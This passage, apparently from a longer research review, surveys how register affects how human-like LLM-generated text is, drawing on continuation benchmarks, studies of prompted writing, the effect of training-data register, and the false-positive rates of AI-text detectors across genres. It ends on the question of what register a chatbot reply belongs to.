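The models' high totals in conversation may reflect a few rare constructions rather than variety that a reader would notice. Standardizing divides each rate by the human spread in that register, which is tiny for a construction that speakers hardly ever use. Suppose a construction occurs once in 2% of human conversations and once in 20% of a model's. Its variance in the model's texts is then about eight times the human figure, so it adds about 8 to the model's total instead of 1. The bookish "in which" may work like this.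 If so, a few rare constructions could also account for part of the models' large distance from people in conversation.

Older open models are not the only ones that produce too little variety in other kinds of text. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), people and six models wrote clues to pictures. Across 12 features, the average distance between two clues was 3.2 for models and 4.7 for people. Nearly all the models' clues (99.8%) fell within the region containing 95% of human clues, but only 23% of human clues fell within the equivalent region for the models. Almost any single model clue could therefore have come from a person, but the models' clues were too uniform as a set.

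### One classifier or five?

Nieth and colleagues also trained a single classifier on all five registers together. It was 88.1% accurate, while the separate classifiers ranged from 92.0% to 98.8% and averaged 94.7%. Pooling the registers therefore more than doubled the error rate, from 5.3% to 11.9%.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They measured 284 features in texts by people and 30 models from ten collections, including news, stories, reviews and scientific writing. A single classifier for all ten collections scored 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Separate classifiers for each collection averaged 0.903, and classifiers trained without any text from the collection they were tested on averaged 0.800.

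These results are weaker evidence for changes of direction than they may seem. A pooled classifier can do worse simply because human language differs between registers. The invented model uses 28 adjectives before a noun per 1,000 words in conversation and 62 in articles, which is too many in both. A cut-off of 22 would separate it from people in conversation, and one of 60 would do so in articles, but no single cut-off works for both. The results do show that the rate of a feature cannot be used to tell whether a text is machine-written unless one knows the register.

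A further test by El Attar and colleagues comes closer to showing that the signs of machine writing change with register. They tried their classifier on four new collections, with machine texts from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both new to the classifier. It scored 0.894 with only three measures of vocabulary richness and 0.811 with all 284 features, so adding the other 281 lowered its score. Some of those features may have misled the classifier because the models were new rather than because the registers were.

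*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares how register and model affect which features are most useful for detecting machine text. The researchers ranked the features, then repeated the ranking with one kind of text or one model left out. Leaving out a kind of text changed the ranking more than leaving out a model did, but the change was moderate. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.83, and measures of vocabulary stayed near the top throughout.

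Few researchers check whether the most human-like model changes with register. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, papers that identify a feature separating human from machine text almost never report what happens to it when the genre changes.

### Would other prompts or newer models change the result?

The ranking could have depended on the wording of the prompt, so Nieth and colleagues wrote four more versions of the conversation prompt, with different phrasing, order and tone. The distances changed, more for the smaller models than for the larger ones, but the ranking stayed the same. They tested only the conversation prompt this way, and all five versions gave the models the same facts about the speakers and the setting, so the test shows little about the effect of a more or less detailed description.

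Adding one, two or three human texts from the register to the prompt as examples usually helped only slightly, and no model reached the human range. The main exception to these small gains was Llama 3.1 8B, which started far from the human texts in stories and news and moved much closer. In conversation, it did better with one example than with two or three.

The researchers also began each answer with "Certainly, here is my answer:". This probably stopped the models from adding their own introductions, but it is a chatbot's opening and may have pushed the rest of the text towards a chatbot's style.

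The choice of models is a more serious limit. None of the seven was a leading model even when the study appeared, and models available in late 2026 are much more capable. The researchers also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Reasoning might help a model plan a text that suits the situation, but it might also make the text less human-like, since the Olmo 3 version trained to reason had the most features that slow readers down. The top of the ranking is also likely to date quickly, because a single release can change how a model writes, as Claude Opus 5.5 showed.

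The ranking may well continue to depend on register even if newer models change the order, but nobody seems to have rerun the experiment on leading models yet. Doing so would not be difficult, because Nieth and colleagues published their code, prompts, human samples and bandwidths, so anyone can place a new model on the same scale.

The closest thing to a replication is slightly older. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček tested 16 models on Biber-style dimensions, in English and Czech, by having them continue human texts. According to their summary in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), every model shifted away from human style overall and shifted further in ways specific to each genre, so they concluded that there is no single "AI language". The models imitated people better in English than in Czech, probably because English dominates their training data. They also matched human levels of narrative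 more closely than human use of indirect reference. With a second language and a different kind of prompt, the study supports the claim that a model's distance from people depends on the register, but it is less direct evidence that the order of the models changes.

Even a model that matched people on MMD in every register would match them only on 67 counts of grammar and vocabulary. Nieth and colleagues note that its texts might still be false or fail to tell a convincing story. They suggest that developers could train models to reduce MMD, which would reward variety as well as the right averages. A model trained this way would need testing with other measures, because it could learn to reproduce the 67 counts without improving in other ways.

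## Is showing a model the register the same as describing the situation?

The two studies that compared models across registers prompted them differently. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček supplied the opening of a human text and asked for the rest. Nieth and colleagues described a situation and left the model to find suitable language. They call the first method explicit-register conditioning and the second implicit-register conditioning.

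A researcher could test a model explicitly on local news by giving it the first half of a report on the closed bridge in Mill Lane. That half shows that the verbs are in the past tense, the sentences are long and full of nouns, and the reporter never writes "I", so the model only has to continue in the same style. To test the model implicitly, the researcher would say that the text is for a local newspaper, supply the facts and ask for a report. The model would then have to infer features such as the past tense from the words "local newspaper", without seeing an example.

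Nieth and colleagues object that continuation mostly tests a model's original training rather than its grasp of register. The objection is partly fair, because a model could extend a pattern without connecting it to any situation. But a poor result on a described task is also ambiguous, because the description may have left out something a human writer would have known. Continuation is also stricter in one respect, since 500 words show an individual author's style as well as the register, and the model has to match both.

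The distinction between the methods is not sharp. Nieth and colleagues classify a prompt with complete human examples as implicit because the examples come from situations other than the one the model must write for. But the examples still show the language of the register, much as the opening of a text does.

### Continuing 500 words of human text

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* is the largest test of the explicit kind. Its English material is BE21, a collection of 500 samples of British English from around 2021, in genres from press reports to romance fiction. Each model received the first 500 words of a sample, and the remaining 1,500 or so served as the human text for comparison.

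Base models simply continued the passage. Instruction-tuned models tended to summarize it or answer questions in it, so the researchers told them to "continue the text in the same manner and style" and said that the facts did not have to be right.

The researchers scored every text on Biber's six dimensions. For each sample, they subtracted the score of the model's continuation from the score of the author's own second part:

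Δv = v(second human part) − v(model)

An author's two parts also differ from each other:

i = v(second human part) − v(first human part)

For each dimension d, the benchmark divides the average shift by the standard error of these human differences, which indicates how much their average would vary from one set of samples to another:

b(d) = average Δv(d) / SE(i(d))

The overall score B combines the six results into one distance from the human texts:

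B = √(b(1)² + b(2)² + … + b(6)²)

Suppose a model's continuations are on average 2 points off on dimension 3, and the differences between two human parts have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 500 samples, the standard error is 4/√500 = 0.18, so b(3) is about 11.2. If the model is only 0.2 points off on dimension 2, where the standard deviation is 3, b(2) is about 1.5. If the other four dimensions match exactly, B is √(11.2² + 1.5²) = 11.3, almost all of it due to dimension 3.

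B depends partly on sample size. With 2,000 samples instead of 500, the standard error would halve and B would double, even though the model wrote no differently. In the example, a score of 11 corresponds to a shift of only half a standard deviation. The ranking of models on the same samples is sound, but the size of a score is hard to interpret alone.

Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in the average, although the researchers' plots of individual texts by genre can reveal them. The second parts of the human texts scored about 1.5 points lower on dimension 1 than the openings, so they were more informational. Model text that matched the style of the opening exactly would therefore still differ slightly in style from the author's second part.

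### Which models kept to the style

The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing in English. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of a human text. The oldest base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well, particularly on dimension 3, where most other models failed.

Most models shifted in the same directions, becoming more informational on dimension 1, more explicit in their references on dimension 3, and less abstract on dimension 5. The shift on dimension 3 was the most consistent. It may partly reflect the known overuse of nominalizations by tuned models, because Biber's measure of explicit reference counts nominalizations. The shift on dimension 5 also fits Reinhart and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o uses few passives.

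One sample comes from a memoir in which the author reflects on having said "Hope so!" all the time without understanding hope. The author's own continuation and the Llama base model's both keep a plain, slightly hesitant voice. GPT-4.5 received 500 words of the author's prose and instructions to keep to the style, but it describes hope as "brave, grounding, life-giving" and gives the narrator a husband who falls ill.

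Fixed phrases show the same tendency. According to *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, which describes the machine texts behind the benchmark, "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the English continuations and never in the human collection. Base models rarely or never use the phrase, but tuned models from several companies use it often.

Tuning did more damage in some registers than in others. Milička and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one that works as a chatbot and one that continues text. On the first two dimensions, they differed substantially in fiction but little in press and academic texts. The researchers treat the continuing version as a base model, but OpenAI had tuned it too, so the difference reflects chat training or the chat format, not tuning as a whole.

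The tuned version of Llama 3.1 went wrong in another way. For some samples, its texts clustered at about −30 on dimension 1 and 7.5 on dimension 4, regardless of the human opening. By comparison, academic prose averages about −15 on dimension 1 in Biber's 1988 study. An average shift for the whole model would not reveal that these texts were unaffected by the opening.

### The ChatGPT prompt and the temperature

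Companies usually put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. In one run, the researchers kept the same human openings but gave GPT-3.5 a leaked copy of ChatGPT's system prompt, which begins with a line that identifies the model as ChatGPT.

The style shifted a great deal, by a similar amount in all kinds of text. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with the short one, and it fell to near the bottom of the English ranking. It also refused to continue about 7% of the English samples, compared with none with the short prompt at the same settings.

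Part of this effect may come from the order of the instructions. The short prompt came before the human text, while in the ChatGPT run the request to continue came after it, because the model largely ignored the request when it came first. Even so, a few paragraphs about the model's role changed its style, although it had 500 words of human text to imitate. Showing a model a register does not cancel a description of the situation that calls for a different one.

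The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At 0 the model always takes the likeliest word, and at 1 it samples from its full range of predictions. They found no systematic effect on the dimensions, since the same model usually scored similarly at both settings. Rallapalli and colleagues likewise found that the choice of model mattered more than the method of picking words. There are exceptions, mostly among older systems. The continuing version of GPT-3.5 did very well at 1 but came second to last in English at 0, and davinci-002 tended to repeat the same sentence at 0.

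### Czech

The researchers repeated the test on 676 texts from Koditex, a Czech collection of similar design, using eight dimensions that Cvrček and other linguists had earlier derived from Czech texts. The models did much worse than in English. The best score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, and even the worst models in English scored only slightly above that. Some models differed clearly from the human texts on all eight dimensions, whereas no model in English differed on every dimension.

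The two sets of scores are not on quite the same scale. The Czech total adds up eight dimensions instead of six, and its standard errors are smaller because it rests on more texts. For shifts of the same relative size, these differences would raise the score by a factor of √(8/6) × √(676/500), or about 1.3, so a Czech 40 is more like an English 30. Even after this adjustment, the best Czech result is still far from Llama's near-human one in English.

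Much of the gap arises because no base model worked properly in Czech. Both versions of Llama 3.1 failed, and at temperature 1, davinci-002 produced strings that the researchers compare to nonsense poetry. The Czech ranking therefore lacks the models that came closest to people in English and consists almost entirely of tuned models.

Some of the distance comes from models breaking down, not from choosing the wrong register. In the human Czech texts, the most frequent four-word sequence occurs about 15 times per million. Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes fell into loops, and one sequence in its texts, roughly "and that is the", occurs 1,921 times per million.

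The most likely cause of the weak Czech results is a shortage of training text. English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training data, and French, the next most common language, 1.8%. For a model to recognise a register from 500 words, its training data must include a good deal of that register, and it will contain even less of a rare register in a small language.

These results cover models released up to early 2025. The newest in the published ranking is GPT-4.5, and the researchers planned to add GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 later. The project's website, the Czech National Corpus' *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, has an interactive chart of the results where readers can open a plot of the individual texts behind each score. Newer or larger models did not reliably do better in 2025, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its rank.

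### When the prompt only names or describes the task

In an early comparison of this kind, Berber Sardinha (2024) used Biber's dimensions to compare texts from older ChatGPT models with human texts, and found systematic differences. Nieth and colleagues point out that the study used a single generic prompt for each register, so the models knew little about any particular occasion. A person asked for "a letter", with no addressee and no reason to write, would also produce something odd.

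*AI or student writing* (2024) compared students' essays, critiques and personal narratives with machine versions of the same assignments. The machine texts were denser, more explicit and less involved. More explicit reference was also the most consistent shift in the continuation test, so it appears whether or not the model has human text to imitate.

Berber Sardinha (2025), in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a study that gave the model a fuller description of each task. The human texts were 500 example texts from textbooks for learners of English, in registers that include essays, informal letters, reviews and CVs. The textbooks' own instructions were too short for ChatGPT-3.5 or relied on pictures, so the researchers had ChatGPT read each human text and write a task that could lead to it. Several hours later, they told it to forget the text and gave it only the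 task.

They placed all the texts on a dimension that runs from personal opinion and engagement with the reader to analysis and technical information. In almost every register, ChatGPT's texts were closer to the technical end than the human ones. The two were similar in essays, reports and CVs, where people also write impersonally, and differed most clearly in registers where people write personally. For example, one of ChatGPT's informal letters about zoos calls them "a nuanced amalgamation of pros and cons" and continues like an essay.

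The human texts in this study are an unusual standard, because textbook authors invented most of them as models for learners to copy. They are also short, at about 214 words on average, so the rates in any single text are unreliable, though the averages over 59 informal letters are more reliable. But a textbook's informal letter is, if anything, more conventional than a real one and should be easier to imitate, and ChatGPT still failed to match it.

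The most informative case is *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026), which compared 100 texts by ChatGPT with 100 by people. The comparison was split evenly between journal articles and textbooks, in biology and history. The study uses three dimensions. The main one runs from dense specialist information to non-technical synthesis, and the other two concern how texts define and evaluate new concepts and how far authors express their own stance.

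ChatGPT reproduced the human patterns moderately well in journal articles and clearly less well in textbooks. It did worst on biology textbooks, because its versions often read like journal articles.

A biology textbook can contain the same facts as a biology article, but its readers know less, so human authors explain terms and spread the information out. ChatGPT's textbook passages kept much of the articles' density, so their grammar changed too little for the less knowledgeable readers.

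The chatbot's success with journal articles is weak evidence by itself that it adapts its language to the register, because a model that wrote dense prose for every task would match them too. Testing whether a model adapts requires comparing its writing in two registers that need different language. The study is small, with an average of 25 texts for each combination of writer, register and discipline, and it covers only one chatbot, so the contrast with history is less certain than the failure in biology.

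### Missing ability or default?

Berber Sardinha argues that the ability itself is missing, and calls this a "register deficit". Developers train models on internet text that isn't labeled for purpose, audience or setting. This text includes many news and encyclopedia articles but few personal letters, classroom conversations or student essays. A model asked for a scarce register therefore approximates it from common ones. Berber Sardinha calls the result "register metamorphosis", in which a text looks like one register but has the grammar of another. For example, a generated conversation may have turns and questions but read like an interview or an FAQ.

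Metamorphosis describes the biology textbooks and the zoo letter well, but the deficit does not easily explain the English results for base models. Llama 3.1 also learned from unlabelled text, yet it kept to the style of human authors across the genres in BE21. Its training had evidently not blended the registers into one average English.

A model that continues a sample of a register may only be extending a pattern, without connecting that pattern to a situation. Rallapalli and colleagues provide some evidence that models can make this connection. Their base models saw no sample of the register, only a line announcing, for example, the full text of a research abstract with a given title. Human texts still often grouped with these base models rather than with the chat models, so a heading was apparently enough to produce roughly suitable grammar. But abstracts, news, recipes and Wikipedia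 articles are all common online, so the argument about scarce registers still holds, as does the argument about scarce languages, which Czech illustrates.

Tuned models, by contrast, tend to keep their dense style even when users clearly ask for another, so the style is more than a default. Milička and colleagues asked for a particular style and supplied 500 words of it, but most tuned models still drifted away from it. Nieth and colleagues gave models up to three complete examples, and none reached the human range.

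The ability may still be there, since a few failed prompts cannot show that no prompt would work, and wording clearly matters. When Dentella and colleagues changed their request, ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries went from nearly indistinguishable to mostly distinct, though they still differed from each other less than human ones do. Milička and colleagues conclude that models can imitate styles convincingly with the right choice of model, prompt and settings, but that most users never look for that combination.

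Which test is relevant depends on how someone uses the model. A novelist who pastes in a chapter and asks for the next page is using the model much as the continuation test does. A teacher who types "write a textbook passage on cell division" gets whatever the model produces from a description alone, and it matters little to that teacher whether the model could have done better with a different prompt.

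An experiment could separate the explanations by giving one model the same biology topics with three kinds of prompt: the words "textbook passage" alone, a full account of the students and what they already know, and a few pages from a real textbook. If the full account were enough to produce textbook prose, the bare request would have been the problem. If only the real pages helped, the model would be able to write like a textbook, but not from a description of the readers. If its passages still read like journal articles with all three prompts, there would be much stronger evidence that this model lacks the ability to write in this register.

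## Does register matter for judgements other than style?

A biology textbook that reads like a journal article has a fault of style. People also judge language technology on, for example, whether it analyses a sentence correctly, answers exam questions, spots machine-written text or understands what a speaker meant. Register affects several of these judgements, though not all, and linguists warned about the problem long before chatbots existed.

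### Programs that misread a register

A tagger is a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Many English words have more than one grammatical role, so the tagger has to choose between them. Biber pointed out in 1993 that the probability of each role depends on register. In fiction, "admitted" is a past-tense verb 77% of the time, as in "she admitted it". In expository prose the figure is 24%, and most of the other cases are participles, as in "patients admitted on Friday".

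A tagger that learned only from fiction and always chose the more common label would be right 77% of the time in fiction and 24% of the time in exposition. If it learned from equal numbers of examples from both, about half would be past-tense verbs, and label frequencies would barely help it choose in either register. Real taggers lose much less accuracy because they also use the neighbouring words, and "was" before "admitted" usually shows which label is correct.

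Parsers, which work out how the parts of a sentence fit together, have to determine which word a prepositional phrase modifies. In "Engineers inspected the bridge with cameras", the phrase "with cameras" modifies "inspected", but in "Engineers inspected the bridge with cracks", "with cracks" modifies "bridge". Biber found that prepositional phrases attach to nouns and verbs in different proportions in editorials and in fiction, so a parser fitted to one will make more errors on the other.

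Parsing accuracy still varies with register when language models do the parsing. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models with the Berkeley Neural Parser, a specialised program trained on news text, on 1,000 sentences, 200 each from dialogue, forums, law, literature and reviews. Every system was much less accurate on these sentences than on news text. The drop is unsurprising for the Berkeley parser, but the language models had presumably read all five kinds of text in training, so some of these sentences may simply be harder to parse.

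Tagging errors also affect research on register. If a tagger makes more mistakes in conversation than in news, part of the measured difference between the two registers comes from those mistakes.

### Training on one register at a time

The register of the training text also affects what a model can do. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, sorted English web pages by register with an automatic classifier and trained a separate small model on each group. Every model had the same design, with 1.71 billion parameters, and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also trained models on five mixtures of registers, on an unsorted sample of the same web pages, and on FineWeb, a widely used filtered collection.

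They then tested each model on nine multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge and common sense. The table shows average accuracy for some of the models. Guessing would score about 0.31.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics and poems | 0.358 |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 0.393 |
| News | 0.418 |
| Interviews and speeches | 0.422 |
| Discussion forums | 0.431 |
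| How-to instructions | 0.447 |
| Opinion (such as reviews and opinion blogs) | 0.447 |
| Descriptions of things or people | 0.452 |
| Unsorted web pages | 0.457 |
| FineWeb | 0.466 |
| Best mixture | 0.475 |

News did surprisingly badly, given how often people treat it as good-quality text, and opinion did surprisingly well. The best mixture had equal parts of how-to instructions, descriptions, opinion, and pages the classifier had labelled as both instructions and information. Removing the opinion texts lowered the score to 0.466. Adding narrative texts to the best mixture gave a score of 0.472, and adding discussion forums as well gave 0.464.

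The larger gaps are convincing, but the smaller ones may be due to chance. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, and a second run on the same text might differ by a few thousandths. The model trained on the best mixture scored only 0.018 higher than the one trained on unsorted web pages, a modest gain given the careful selection. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the differences might shrink in larger models, which could learn enough from any reasonable mixture.

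The ranking of registers depended on the benchmark. The model trained on how-to instructions was nearly the best on a test of physical common sense but one of the worst on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Training on narrative texts helped with questions about social situations, but the resulting model barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. An average over benchmarks can therefore hide a register's strengths.

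These results may reflect the content of the registers rather than their grammar. Instructions contain many facts about physical objects, and encyclopedic pages contain facts that turn up in exams. Separating the two effects would require training models on the same facts written in different registers.

None of the nine benchmarks tests writing or conversation, a gap Myntti and colleagues acknowledge for lyrics. A developer who relied on these scores might leave forum discussions and interviews out of the training data because they lowered the averages. The model would then see less of the language closest to everyday talk, and Nieth and colleagues found that models already differ most from people in conversation.

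### False accusations by type of text

Programs that detect machine-written text can mislabel human writing as machine-written or miss text that a machine wrote, and both error rates can change with register. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers were less accurate on research abstracts, and classifiers trained separately for each register have done better than those trained on all registers together.

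In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) tested a detector trained on varied human and machine text. It wrongly flagged as machine-written one of 1,199 human news articles (0.08%), but 16.95% of human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles.

If an editor ran the detector on 1,000 Wikipedia introductions, 100 of them machine-written, it would wrongly flag about 153 of the 900 human-written ones. Even if it caught all 100 machine-written ones, about 60% of the introductions it flagged would be human-written. Among 1,000 news articles with the same proportions, it would wrongly flag about one.

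Morloher and colleagues caution that the machine-written Wikipedia texts came from an older model than the machine-written news, which makes the two tests hard to compare. The difference in models may affect the share of machine texts caught, but it cannot explain the false accusations, which involve only human writing. Morloher and colleagues suggest that the predictability of the wording varies unusually little in Wikipedia's formal prose, and that the detector treats this evenness as a sign of machine writing. That would fit Dentella and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's essays resembled human Wikipedia entries. However, a second version of the detector, trained on questions and answers, flagged 43% of the human news articles as machine-written, so the detector's training matters at least as much as the register of the text.

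Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, ran free AI-text detectors on three collections of purely human text: 1,630 stories, 5,000 essays by secondary-school students and 5,000 sets of posts from X. The table gives the share of these texts that some of the detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written. The last column shows how many machine texts the same detector caught in other collections.

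| Detector | Stories flagged | Essays flagged | Posts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 10% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| RADAR | 82% | 32% | 100% | 66% |
| Zippy (LZMA version) | 5% | 66% | 4% | 43% |
| DeTeCtive (OUTFOX version) | 30% | 8% | 67% | 93% |

The detectors did not all fail on the same register. A teacher who chose Zippy for its results on stories and posts would wrongly accuse two students in three. The posts averaged 26 words, so RADAR's failure on them may have more to do with length than with informal language. No system that Stowe and Patil tested correctly classified more than 80% of both human and machine texts.

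Which detector performs best also depends on register. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, tested 14 detectors on 32,000 texts, with machine versions by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models. They report the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector called Rank was the best of the 14 on research abstracts, at 0.876, but reached only 0.511 on Yelp reviews. DetectGPT was eighth on abstracts, at 0.722, and first on stories, at 0.797.

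The performance of detectors of machine-written text also varies by kind of text in Chinese. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) compared detectors across five kinds, including legal writing. The same kinds were hard for detectors that need no training examples, whether a machine had written the whole text or a person had written part of it. For trained detectors, the hardest kind varied.

Commercial detectors are far more reliable, and register matters less to them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) on news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. None wrongly flagged more than 2.4% of the human texts in any genre, whereas an older open detector wrongly flagged between 31% (product reviews) and 78% (news articles). The researchers chose the best cut-off score for each detector and genre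 using the same texts they measured errors on. This favoured the detectors, and someone who uses a single cut-off for all genres may see more errors.

Epoch AI, a research group, used the detectors' default settings instead. It collected 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages in the same genres. When the models were given a short, ordinary request, the detectors from Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed at most 1% of the machine passages in every genre. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages as machine-written. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction, compared with 1% of the blogs and 1% of the scientific writing.

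Register mattered much more when Epoch AI showed a model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific passages but only 1% to 5% of the fiction. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific passages, although that figure comes from only 33 texts. One possible reason is that dense, impersonal prose is normal in science, so fewer of a model's habits give it away there than in a short story.

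Originality.ai produced the most false positives in fiction, and it also missed the fewest imitations there. We would expect this if the detector generally gives fiction higher scores, whoever wrote it. A higher cut-off for fiction might reduce the false positives, but the detector would then miss more imitations.

A cut-off for detecting AI text may not work on texts unlike the benchmark it was chosen on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that an open version of Pangram, set to flag 1% of human benchmark text, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages in a human control set. These rates are somewhat too high, because any machine text flagged among the control pages counts as a false positive. Bilingual pages are not a register, but the result shows why an error rate should be reported with a description of the texts it was measured on.

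### Slang, Pidgin and sarcasm

A model might understand edited prose well and still misread a text message or a joke between friends. Recent studies show signs of this, but few test a model on the same task in both edited and informal language, so the size of the gap is unclear.

*Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven small models on 377 slang expressions from Australian and Indian English. One was "prepone", an Indian word for moving an event to an earlier time. Each expression was removed from an example sentence, and the models had to fill the gap. They chose the right expression from four options 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they had to supply the expression themselves, they were right 2% to 4% of the time.

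The second figure overstates the problem. In "Far out, I can't believe how much that concert ticket cost!", the word "wow" would fit well, but the test counts it as wrong. When Dilsiz and colleagues examined one model's worst answers, many had roughly the right tone or topic and lacked only the regional expression. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading systems. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a much larger model, did well on a wide range of slang tasks, although its knowledge of slang was structured differently from human usage.

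Slang depends partly on register, since people use it in relaxed situations, and partly on dialect, since it varies from place to place. The models in *Far Out* chose the right expression 54% of the time for Indian English and 44% for Australian English. The situation is equally informal in both, so something other than register must explain the difference, perhaps the amount of each variety in the training data.

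*The Register Gap* (Achi, 2026) uses "register" to mean language variety, which may be Standard English, Nigerian English, Nigerian Pidgin, or a mixture. But its best example depends on register in the sense of situation. "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but bitter sarcasm when a customer says it to a mechanic after three failed repairs. A system that ignores the situation must misread one of them.

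Achi wrote 30 such items, each with a description of the context, and was the only person to decide the correct answers. Three models then labelled the variety, the speaker's intention, the emotion and several other things. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the variety correctly in 10 of the 30 items, and in 22 when the prompt explained the categories.

The model identified the speaker's intention correctly 26 times out of 30 with each prompt. Achi argues that mistaking the variety leads to further errors, but here 12 more correct labels did not improve accuracy on intention. The model may be able to interpret Pidgin without labelling it as Achi would.

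Thirty invented items can show that a particular misreading happens, but not how often it happens in real discussion. A score of 26 correct answers out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 95%. Achi also concludes that general ability and cultural competence are separate, because Flash scored higher overall than the more capable GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gap of 5 to 8 points on a 100-point scale is too small to establish this with so few items. The scores also pool all four varieties, so they don't show whether Pidgin was harder for the models than Standard English.

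### Tasks with one right answer

Register matters least when an answer is judged only on correctness. If a model has to add up the thickness of four books, "188 mm" is right whether it comes in a chatty sentence or a formal one. A scorer can ignore register here and has no need to compare the reply with human prose.

The register of the question might still matter. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested this with 70 questions ranging from very formal to very informal. The most formal questions seemed to get the worst answers, but nine runs had failed for reasons unrelated to wording. Without those runs, relevance, clarity and staying on topic had top scores at every level of formality, and completeness varied without a clear trend. The researchers found no strong evidence that formality affected the answers, but with only 9 to 15 questions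 at each level and three measures at their maximum, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with less reassuring results. The researchers took 1,500 problems from two mathematics benchmarks and MMLU, and had a language model reword them without changing the answers. Some rewordings changed the tone or setting, for example by making the request very polite or addressing it to an artist or a chef. Others rearranged the problem or renamed things in it. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording, but answered only 38.2% correctly in every wording.

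That fall looks larger than it is because the model loses credit for a problem if it fails a single rewording. The benchmarks averaged about 20 rewordings per problem. If each rewording had an independent 4.4% chance of turning a correct answer into a wrong one, about 41% of the correct answers would stay correct across all 20, which is close to Phi-4's result. Its accuracy on a typical rewording could therefore be quite near its original score.

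Some rewordings don't change the register. In one example, Phi-4 still answered correctly when the request began "Would you be so kind", but failed when the rewording split the problem into a series of questions. However, rewriting problems for a particular profession, which changes the participants and setting, was among the more damaging kinds of rewording. The eight models tested were small or medium-sized. Language models generated the rewordings and checked that the answers stayed the same.

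## What should a model's own replies be compared with?

A researcher can compare a model's news reports with those of human reporters. It is harder to find human writing to compare with an ordinary chatbot reply, because nobody wrote such replies before chatbots existed.

### What kind of text is a chatbot reply?

Some chatbot output has an obvious human counterpart. If a user asks for a cover letter, the result is meant for an employer, and we can compare it with other cover letters. The model addresses the user only in the surrounding sentences, such as "Here's a draft." But if the user asks why the Mill Lane bridge is shut, the whole text is a reply to that user. The table compares the situation of such a reply with the situations of four human registers.

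| | Chatbot reply | Forum answer | Service chat | Encyclopedia entry | Colleague's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | One user | Whoever asked, and later visitors | One customer | Anyone | One or a few colleagues |
| Can the reader answer? | At once | Yes, often hours later | At once | No | Yes, often the same day |
| Shared knowledge | Mostly what the chat contains | The question | The customer's order or account | Little | A history of working together |
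| Production | Word by word, in seconds | Time to edit | Under time pressure | Repeated revision | Time to reread |
| Purpose | Whatever the user wants | To solve one problem | To settle a request or complaint | To inform | To get work done |

A chatbot reply doesn't match any of the four in every row. It is as interactive as a service chat, but it can be about anything, and the model often has as little information about its reader as an encyclopedia writer does.

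The production circumstances of a model's replies are unusual. A model normally picks each word in turn and cannot go back to change one, which is more like speaking than writing, but it does not have to fill pauses while it plans. Developers also adjust models using people's ratings of sample replies, so the style of the replies partly reflects what raters liked.

Linguistic evidence places replies between personal and impersonal writing. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how far a text sounds like a particular person talking. They had GPT-2, an early language model, estimate how likely the text is after "he said" or "she said", compared with "it said":

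tone = log (probability after "he said" or "she said" / probability after "it said")

"Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below zero. Chatbot replies scored lower than people's answers to the same prompts but higher than web pages in general.

Users also write differently to chatbots. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), people's messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal than their messages to chatbots, and 5.3% more grammatically fluent. A chat with a model therefore differs from a service chat with a human agent in the user's messages as well as the replies.

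It seems reasonable to call the chatbot reply a new register, since its situation is new and users have already adapted to it. It is unclear how distinctive the language of the replies is, partly because a close human match is hard to find. Clark and colleagues, for example, compared models' chat with film subtitles.

### Dimensions that take in machine texts

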